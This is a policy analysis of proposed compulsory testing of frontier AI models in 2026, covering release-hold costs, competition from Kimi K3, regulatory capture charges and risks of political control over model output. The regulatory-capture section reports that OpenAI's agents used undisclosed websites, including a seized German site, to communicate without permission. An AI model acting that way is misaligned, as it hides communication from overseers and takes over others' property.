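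Foreign developers and developers of open models are more likely to escape an American hold. According to Epoch AI, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The gap in cyber capabilities was wider, six to seven months in October. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four months. The next table shows how much of each lead would be visible to customers if only the leader had to wait.

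| Lead | Without a hold | With a 30-day hold | With a 60-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median model at the top of Epoch's index | 7 weeks | Under 3 weeks | None |
| Closed models over open ones, general ability | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Closed models over open ones, cyber | 6–7 months | 5–6 months | 4–5 months |
| American models over Chinese ones, average since 2023 | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

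The lead would shrink by a month once, not by another month with every release, because developers can keep working during each hold.

A hold that shortens a developer's lead on the market may not shorten its lead in research. During the hold, the developer's own staff can use the new model to write code, run experiments and build its successor, while outsiders can't use it. If every developer has to wait, the hold gives none of them extra research time, and a developer that was two months ahead stays two months ahead.

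An exempt rival could eventually narrow the research lead as well. During the hold, it could win customers, learn from how they use its model and spend the revenue on researchers and chips. A month of this might not matter much, but a rival that was always first to market might gain a lasting advantage. But a hold would also delay distillation, because rivals could not yet collect the new model's answers to train on. *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026) reports that American officials and Anthropic accuse Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of distilling American models. Moonshot denies it.

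The June directive harmed research more than a hold would, because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models.

### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, a week after the broad release of GPT-5.6, and promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead "gone" and warned that tougher safety rules could slow American developers just as China sped up. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

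Opponents of compulsory review quickly cited Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 in their arguments. David Sacks, an investor who used to lead AI policy at the White House, said that bans on data centres, state regulations and plans for federal agencies to "pre-approve frontier models" are "how you lose the AI race" (ANI, *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic*).

The launch is poor evidence for that claim. No federal agency had statutory power to approve models, and the two American delays that summer lasted 19 and 13 days. Moonshot would have needed much longer to develop and train a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so the delays can't explain how good it was. Others drew different lessons from the launch. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned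 how much American companies were spending.

The American lead also hadn't disappeared. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judged the model at least four months behind the best closed models and more likely six, roughly in line with the trend in Chinese models. Dean Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI, thought it matched the best public models of early 2026 in coding sessions, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Ball works for a competitor, but government testers also found a gap, rating the model significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks in the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Delaying an American release therefore looks more damaging if the aim is to sell website-building tools than if it is to stay ahead in hacking and defence.

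Moonshot also ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions within two days. Such shortages limit how many customers a rival can take during a month's hold, though they matter less once the weights are public and other companies can run the model on their own servers. The Decoder puts Kimi K3's average cost per task at $0.94, only slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04.

The competition argument is more convincing about foreign customers. A company in Canada or Germany that downloads Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Washington or Moonshot decides. After June, it had good reason to accept a somewhat weaker model in exchange for that security. A predictable hold gives foreign customers less reason to switch, because it delays a new product without taking away one they already use.

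Exemptions can make the problem worse. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the administration's voluntary framework leaves out open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thinks this could benefit Chinese developers, since many of the best open models are Chinese. The exemption also covers American open models, so it may mainly favour open developers over closed ones. Applying the same hold to Chinese companies that sell in the United States would help, but it would not stop Americans from downloading their models.

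### Approval delays for medical devices

Economists have studied approval delays more closely in medicine. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Dora Stern (2017) compared US Food and Drug Administration reviews of pioneer high-risk medical devices, the first of their kind, with reviews of the devices that followed. The pioneers spent 34% longer in review, a difference of about 7.2 months. She roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs at least 7% of the total expected expense of bringing such a device to market.

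Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. They fell considerably when the agency published objective guidelines for a type of device, so much of the delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what evidence the agency wanted. The study is observational, since companies choose which devices to develop and the agency chooses when to publish guidelines, but comparing pioneering devices with later ones is much more informative than comparing regulated industries with unregulated ones.

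The 7% figure doesn't apply well to AI. Device reviews can last for years, and a device stays off the market until the agency approves it, whereas the American AI Security Act would let a developer release its model if the review ran late. But a month's delay matters more for a frontier model, which a rival may overtake within weeks, than for a heart valve that surgeons will use for a decade.

The finding about guidelines applies better to AI. Each new frontier model may have abilities that officials have never had to judge, so its developer is often like a pioneer. Publishing which tests are required and which results would lengthen a hold could shorten reviews without weakening them. This would help most where the law sets no deadline, as with the Act's requirement that developers carry out the NSA's recommendations.

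### Compared with a sudden ban or an accident

Supporters of compulsory testing can reply that a developer without a predictable review still risks a sudden ban. Whether the review is cheaper depends largely on when it starts. A developer that lost a full month of sales to a hold would lose $1.1 billion, more than the $680 million it would lose in a 19-day shutdown, so on sales alone it would do better to risk the shutdown. If it submitted the model four weeks before the planned release, the hold would cost about $70 million. That would be worth paying if the review lowered the chance of a 19-day shutdown by more than about 10 percentage points.

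A ban harms developers beyond lost sales, because it also breaks customers' products and frightens investors. But a review prevents that harm only if it makes bans less likely, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 even though government testers had already examined it.

An accident could cost a developer far more than a delayed release. After the two 737 MAX crashes, American regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. A hold that cost a developer $1.1 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an equally expensive accident by 5.4 percentage points. If the developer submitted the model early, a reduction of 0.4 points would be enough.

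Both figures leave out the losses of victims, which the developer might never have to pay for in full, and the losses of other developers. If a company released a model without testing it carefully and the model caused a disaster, officials might restrict every model with similar abilities. Companies that had tested their own models carefully could then lose months of sales.

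## Why do leading developers now ask for compulsory testing, and is that regulatory capture?

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress to impose some of these costs on them. OpenAI wants the government to test the most capable models before release, and Anthropic wants it to be able to block dangerous ones. Critics such as David Sacks call this regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Outsiders cannot see the companies' motives, so they have to judge the charge by what the companies asked for, when they asked, and who would gain.

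### OpenAI's changes of position

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) suggested licensing or registration for the "development and release" of models above a capability threshold. These proposals went further than OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, which would let officials test a model but not block its release. According to GeekWire, Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train such models, including his own.

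OpenAI had been less keen on strict rules in Europe. In June 2023, Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category.

In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required any developer whose model cost more than $100 million to train to write a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut the model down. In a letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that dangers such as biological weapons were a matter for federal agencies, and that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers out of California. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

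Wiener was nearly right, since OpenAI's letter objected to enforcement by state agencies but did not dispute the safety duties. It also named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, none of which would have required developers to test their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. The following March, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect developers from state AI laws in return for their voluntary cooperation with federal testers.

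In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. In the introduction to *Transcript*, a transcript of the hearing, Lima-Strong (2025) reports that Altman rejected any requirement for developers to vet their systems before launch, but Cruz had asked only about government approval. At the same hearing Altman agreed that risk-based regulation made sense, though he worried about officials setting standards too early.

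OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint therefore reverses the company's stance on compulsory rules, but not what Altman told Cruz about approval. The company held to that position later that month, when officials helped choose the first customers for GPT-5.6. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI complained that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, and said it was working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases". According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American developer in advance to restrict a launch.

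OpenAI's tone changed over the summer. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, which would strengthen SB 53, the transparency law it had lobbied against a year before. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that in early September Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, a "productive process".

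On 9 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before it adjourned in December. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he called for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. He also described a "gate", or check on a model's behaviour before deployment, that OpenAI had introduced for its own internal use of Astra. He did not ask Congress to require the gate of anyone, though The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* includes a mandatory gate among his requests.

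### Anthropic's move toward release authority

Anthropic also began by asking for weaker rules. In July 2024 it urged California's legislators to remove the new regulator from SB 1047 and to punish companies mainly after a disaster, not for poor precautions beforehand. The legislators made some of the changes. On 21 August, the day OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, but said it wasn't certain of this.

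In 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal law that would make large developers publish their safety plans, and it endorsed SB 53. By June 2026 it wanted the government to have authority to block or deter dangerous releases. This was a large change, because Anthropic had opposed enforcement before harm occurred. Its October draft moved partway back toward that earlier position by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent.

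Anthropic also opposes letting Congress override state safety laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. Even then, it wants states to remain free to regulate other matters, such as child safety and consumer protection.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's record resembles OpenAI's. In 2023 it proposed licences for highly capable models and a new agency to issue them. At the 2025 hearing its president, Brad Smith, agreed with Altman and warned against "pre-approval requirements", including those imposed by states. Google was less supportive of licensing from the start. In 2023 it told the Commerce Department that it would rather have NIST advise existing regulators than have Congress create a "Department of AI".

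Both companies, along with xAI, agreed to voluntary testing by CAISI in May 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering compulsory review. The companies may have hoped to prevent compulsory review, but they must have started negotiating well before the reports appeared, so the timing is weak evidence of that motive.

Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, has more to lose from rules on open releases. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture by exaggerating AI's dangers. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, supported regulation in 2024, saying California should probably pass SB 1047. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI have not campaigned for compulsory federal testing as prominently as OpenAI or Anthropic.

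All of them except Microsoft signed the White House accord in September 2026. The signatories promised controls, audits and regular meetings to set AI safety standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might still face a claim for deceiving customers.

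### Four explanations

Developers might want compulsory rules for several reasons at once. The table sets out what four of them would lead one to expect.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capabilities and incidents | Support grows as models become more dangerous, even for costly rules | OpenAI's requests in August and September followed the Hugging Face breach | Altman proposed licences in 2023 but rejected approval in 2025, when models were stronger |
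| Fear of arbitrary government action | Requests for known tests, deadlines and no veto | OpenAI's blueprint includes a deadline and no veto | Anthropic asked for the government to have more power over releases |
| Escape from state laws | Support for federal rules only if they override the states | OpenAI's 2024 letter and its 2025 request for protection | OpenAI endorsed four California bills in September 2026 |
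| Advantage over rivals | Support for duties the company already meets and smaller rivals don't | OpenAI already does much of what it wants the law to require | Both companies would exempt small developers |

Incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's latest requests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the September call followed a report that the company's agents had used more than 10 previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission. OpenAI had known for weeks that agents had taken over a German website for this purpose, but had not disclosed it. Lehane wrote that the recent jump in capabilities had led the company to support some bills it had not endorsed before.

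The same incidents also gave OpenAI a reason to look responsible. Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might trust a company more if it welcomed oversight. A company would have asked for stricter rules that summer whether it was sincerely alarmed or worried about its reputation.

Fear of arbitrary action explains the form of OpenAI's proposals, and may have strengthened the company's interest in a statute that summer, but it probably didn't create that interest. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school called the government's informal control over releases "a backdoor licensing regime". A company subject to such control might well prefer a compulsory test with a deadline. But OpenAI published its blueprint before Commerce restricted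 Fable 5 and before officials slowed GPT-5.6. In the announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the company praised Trump's new order as an important step forward.

Developers' desire to escape state laws was a good explanation in 2024 and 2025. It is weaker now because Lehane wants states to keep legislating until Congress acts, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". He gave up little by supporting California's four bills, though, because the legislature had already passed them. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also personally funds Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. OpenAI would benefit if the group succeeded.

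OpenAI's earlier changes of position also fit a simpler explanation, that it told politicians what they wanted to hear. Altman proposed licences to a Senate panel that was eager to regulate, and rejected government approval before a chairman who opposed it. This explanation fits September 2026 less well, because OpenAI asked for new AI rules while the president was rejecting them.

### What counts as capture

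The best-known account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's from 1971, which argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. He tested this partly by looking at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where rail freight travelled too far for trucks to compete, which suggests that railways had influenced the limits elsewhere.

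A company can benefit from a good rule, so its gain alone doesn't prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter definition, under which regulation must consistently move away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry must have deliberately caused the shift. Nobody can show this for compulsory AI testing in the United States, because Congress hasn't enacted it. The evidence can show only whether the proposals would make capture likely.

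An industry can capture a testing system in several ways. It can support rules that cost new competitors more than they cost established companies. It can write the tests, or hire the people who run them. And if testers need a company's permission to see its models, they may soften their findings to keep that access.

Some of this appears to have happened in other industries. Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990) found that after the US government tightened its drug approval rules in 1962, research became much less productive at small drug makers. The largest companies' research suffered only moderately, and they gained more from reduced competition than they lost. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found a similar pattern after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% in the short run, and the suppliers' market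 became about 17% more concentrated. Both rules may still have been worthwhile for patients and internet users, but they show that regulation can strengthen large companies without being designed to.

There is less research on AI companies' influence. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies might capture it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews show what experts worry about, but not how often companies succeed.

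OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Spending doesn't show which rules a company would accept in private, and both sides of this debate spend heavily.

### Would the proposals shut out rivals?

In October 2025, while he was still running AI policy at the White House, Sacks said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The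 investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, and Dario Amodei rejected the charge (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026 and warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices that issue American driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Sacks's theory is that Anthropic wants rules that only it can easily follow. Amodei replied that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones.

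The economic argument behind the accusation is sound, because a fixed compliance cost burdens small developers more than large ones. Suppose a testing law costs every covered developer $10 million a year. That would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's $65 billion in annualised revenue, but half the revenue of a startup that earned $20 million. In 2025, when OpenAI was arguing for fewer state rules, it itself warned in a letter to Governor Newsom that large companies can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

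Anthropic's thresholds for revenue and research spending would leave small companies out, and Lehane wants duties only for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, so the texts don't support the claim that the developers want to place these costs on startups. The proposals that would burden small companies most come from legislators. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no minimum company size, and Jayapal's framework would make even small AI companies apply for a charter.

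A startup that wanted to compete at the frontier would still have to cross one of these thresholds eventually. It might come under the law by spending more than $1 billion on research before it earned anything. But $10 million in compliance costs would be only 1% of that budget. The cost of chips, electricity and researchers keeps out far more competitors than a test would.

A hold period could hurt a newcomer more than an established developer, which can sell its older models while it waits. A startup launching its first model has nothing else to sell. If it spent $100 million a month, a 60-day hold would use up about $200 million of its investors' money before the first sale. Congress could reduce this disadvantage by having a developer's first covered model reviewed ahead of updates from established companies.

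Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring OpenAI wants in California could create a "moat" around established companies if legislators extended it to smaller ones. He added that the protections might be necessary. SB 53's main duties currently cover only large developers, so the risk of a moat depends on whether legislators lower the revenue limit.

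Rules on safeguards could also favour companies that keep their weights private. A regulator that judged models with their filters on would be more likely to approve one that runs on its developer's servers than an equally capable model that anyone can download and alter. OpenAI and Anthropic both say a law should leave room for open models, but they would gain if frontier developers could no longer publish weights. Safety is a real reason to treat the two kinds of release differently. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the companies' gain would become capture only if they pushed the restriction beyond what safety required.

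Exempting small companies also has a drawback, because Anthropic's framework would not apply to a startup that trained a model as capable as Mythos Preview while staying below the thresholds. A law based only on capability would cover that model but might burden more small developers. Legislators could exempt small companies from most duties and still require a quick government test of any model that seemed as capable as frontier models.

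Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy food-safety regulation. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants are a poor comparison for an industry that only a few companies can afford to compete in. The comparison also leaves out how a company might benefit from influence over the inspector.

### Who writes and runs the tests

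Even a law with perfect thresholds could leave the largest developers in control of the tests. They have the most experience of testing frontier models, so officials ask them for help. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, for example, created ExploitGym with OpenAI and other frontier developers. Companies that help write a test can learn in advance what scores well on it. They can also recommend methods that suit their own models, or a pass mark that their next model will meet.

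European standards committees show how industry can dominate technical work. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee writing detailed standards for the EU AI Act. It found that just over half of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, while about 9% represented civil-society groups. A member's employer doesn't prove how that member votes, but companies can clearly afford to send more people to such meetings. The White House accord would give industry more control, because its signatories would set standards among themselves.

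People also move between the companies and the government. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to the office that became CAISI, and Dean Ball went from the White House to OpenAI. Testing offices need people who have worked at developers, since few others know how frontier models work. But an official who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to offend it.

Research on the "revolving door" is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners approved more applications from companies that later hired them, and that these patents seemed to be of lower quality. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show how skilled they were. But there was some evidence of leniency among those who joined firms that defended clients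 against the commission. A model tester is probably closer to the patent examiner, because the companies whose models they test are also their most likely future employers.

Excluding everyone with industry ties would also weaken CAISI. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House removed Collin Burns as its director amid concern about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up shares in the company and moved across the country to take the job. If giving up his financial interest in Anthropic's success wasn't enough, CAISI will find it hard to recruit anyone who has worked on a frontier model.

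### Is voluntary testing safer from capture?

The best argument from regulatory capture for keeping testing voluntary is that developers have less to gain from capturing an office with no power over them, because such an office can't delay a rival's release or approve a dangerous model. If an agency could delay a competitor's launch for months, every large developer would have a reason to befriend its staff and send it alarming reports about the others.

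Something like this can already happen without a statute. In June, Amazon's warning about a jailbreak led Commerce to restrict Anthropic's models. Amazon sells its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it had reasons to want Anthropic to succeed. Nobody has shown that Amazon acted to hurt a competitor. Still, officials based a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars partly on a company's private report, with no published rule for checking it.

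Voluntary testing is also more exposed to one kind of capture. CAISI can examine a model only if the developer agrees, so it could lose access to the next one if it publishes a harsh finding. Compelled access would remove this threat. Officials and large developers can design a voluntary system in private, as they did with the White House framework, whereas an agency writing binding rules would normally have to respond to comments from anyone affected, including startups.

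If governments could compel access but not block releases, testers would no longer depend on companies' goodwill for access, and rivals would gain little from influencing an office that couldn't stop a launch. But an unfavourable report could still damage a company, so developers would keep trying to influence the tests.

### Remedies

California has started by setting rules for those who assess AI developers. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a process for the state to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which sets registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. OpenAI supported both. These laws make it harder to present a developer's close business partner as an independent assessor, but an assessor that a developer chooses and pays still has a reason to please that developer.

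An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied private auditors who measured pollution at industrial plants. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

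Pollution is much easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model, so the same changes might achieve less in AI. The study is still a strong reason to assign evaluators randomly for every compulsory assessment, not only for the high-stakes cases where Anthropic suggests it. This would require enough qualified evaluators, and for now there are few.

Government testers need money that doesn't depend on pleasing developers. Congress could fund CAISI from taxes or charge large developers a fixed fee. If five companies shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, or about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Congress would have to set the fee in law. American drug makers also pay for the review of their products, but their regulator negotiates the terms with them every five years, and critics say this gives the industry too much influence.

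Outside scientists could set the pass marks to limit developers' control over the tests, with advice from small and open developers as well as large ones. Companies would still need to explain how their systems work, but the testing agency could publish the companies' advice, with commercial secrets removed, so others could see whose suggestions it had adopted.

Staff who had worked for a developer could stay out of decisions about its models for a year or two, and out of decisions about its closest rivals' models if they still owned that developer's shares. Congress could also bar senior testers from joining a company they had recently assessed. A long ban would make it harder to recruit people who can already earn more in industry, so it should be stricter for the officials who decide on a release than for the engineers who run the tests.

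## Could release authority be used to control what models say?

Release authority raises the worry that officials would use it to influence companies, and in particular what their models tell people about politics. It also raises the opposite worry, regulatory capture, in which companies influence the government.

### How a company could give way without an order

Suppose that two weeks into a government review, an official mentions to the developer, without asking for anything, that the White House disliked the model's answers about tariffs. The developer could change those answers the same afternoon by editing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The edit would cost almost nothing, whereas losing another month of sales could cost a company of Anthropic's size about $1.1 billion. The model would then pass its cyber and biology tests, and the official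 record would not mention tariffs.

A developer that expected officials to remark on its model's political answers might edit them before submitting the model, so officials might never need to say anything. A demand to change those answers would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, but someone would have to prove that officials had made it, and the company would have little reason to complain once its model was on sale.

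In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Turner Loesel (2026) argues that pre-release vetting would give any administration leverage over what models say. He expects the government to start by requiring guardrails against cyberweapons and later to demand an explanation of why a model "disagrees with federal policy on X". His example is China, which began requiring security assessments and registration for public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied that the models reflected "core socialist values". China's government already censored the press, so the example is stronger evidence that governments can use release authority for censorship than that having this authority leads them to censor.

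Companies don't always give way. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 with a $200 million contract at stake. But the contract equals only about 0.3% of the company's annualised revenue in August, and a delay to a flagship model would put far more money at risk.

### Refusals, early access and other sanctions

Refusing a release gives officials the most leverage, but it is hard to hide, because customers notice when a model doesn't come out and journalists ask why.

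Officials' power to choose who gets a model early attracts less attention. On 26 June 2026 officials had a say in who got both GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. A university or newspaper that wanted a model early would have a reason not to annoy the officials who decide, even though controlling access doesn't change the model's answers.

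Officials can also threaten sanctions unrelated to a release law, such as lost contracts, export controls or a consumer-protection investigation. These can affect speech without anyone objecting to a particular answer. If a sanction takes a model offline, for example, users lose access to all of its answers. The Cato Institute argues that the use of export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that such controls can damage free expression more than pressure over particular kinds of speech.

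### The administration's interest in political bias

President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order governs only purchasing, and a government has more freedom to choose its own software than to regulate everyone else's. A developer could sell agencies a separate version, though changing the model for everyone might be cheaper.

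The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, went further on 1 July 2026 by proposing a policy under which a company might be deceiving customers if it secretly steered a chatbot toward ideological goals. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) gives the commission's example of a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". A company could avoid liability by telling customers about the steering, but a notice "buried in terms of service" would not be enough.

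This theory could cover a lot of ordinary behaviour. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) lists avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal exposure among the kinds of steering that concern the commission, and most developers do some of both. However, the commission said it does not plan to stop companies from imposing limits that prevent cyberattacks.

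Opponents focused on who would decide what counts as accurate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). A Washington Post investigation that week found that most leading chatbots leaned left and that ChatGPT leaned furthest, according to SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias*. If the FTC wanted to pursue left-leaning models, it could have used these findings to decide which to pursue first.

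The legal threat is narrower than the political language. Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* (2026), which still described the policy as a proposal in September, explains that the policy concerns what companies promise about their chatbots, not every answer the chatbots give. A developer that promised neutrality while deliberately favouring one side would be at risk, but one that openly sold a conservative or progressive chatbot might not be. The commission has no power over releases. Its proposal matters here mainly because it shows that the administration wants to influence political answers, and release authority would make that easier.

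### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration's treatment of Anthropic is stronger evidence that it will punish a company over how its models behave. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026 under two laws. The designation let the Pentagon bar Anthropic's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

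Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the first, made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise military systems. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system. The majority held that the person need not be hostile, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The majority also found "no causal connection" between the designation and Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain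 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It concluded that the Pentagon acted because the contract talks failed. The different laws explain why only the second designation survived, but not why the judges disagreed about motive. The California injunction still stands, but the Pentagon can enforce the second designation while Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the evidence of risk in the appeals court's decision included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The military has good reason to worry about software that might refuse an instruction in combat. But if Congress let officials block any model that posed a "national security risk", officials could cite this decision to argue that a model's refusals are such a risk.

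### Threats of further export controls

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and manages the government's relationship with AI developers. In an October interview with The Information, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line and also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

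Michael said Anthropic had refused to pull back a model after the government learned of a jailbreak, and was under export controls within two hours. If his account is right, the June directive looks more like a penalty for refusing a request than it did from the public record. But the request he described was about a security flaw, not politics.

His other remarks were more closely related to what models say. SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것*, a South Korean report on the interview, describes his objection to a feature that lets Claude end conversations with abusive users. He said he would not allow Anthropic's models in the Pentagon while such moral principles were built into the software. He was talking about military purchasing, but he also helps oversee the companies' relations with the whole government.

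### Has the government made political content a condition of release?

No public evidence shows that American officials have demanded a change in a model's political content as a condition of release. Conner finds it "easy to imagine" secret demands of this kind, but he documents none.

The known conditions concerned security. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Leicht says Anthropic had to explain at length how its filters would make Fable 5 refuse dangerous requests. The remark on record that most suggests control over what the model says is Commerce Secretary Lutnick's claim that officials had ensured its "alignment" with US interests. He didn't define the term, and he might have meant only the new filter, since developers use "alignment" for making a model behave as intended.

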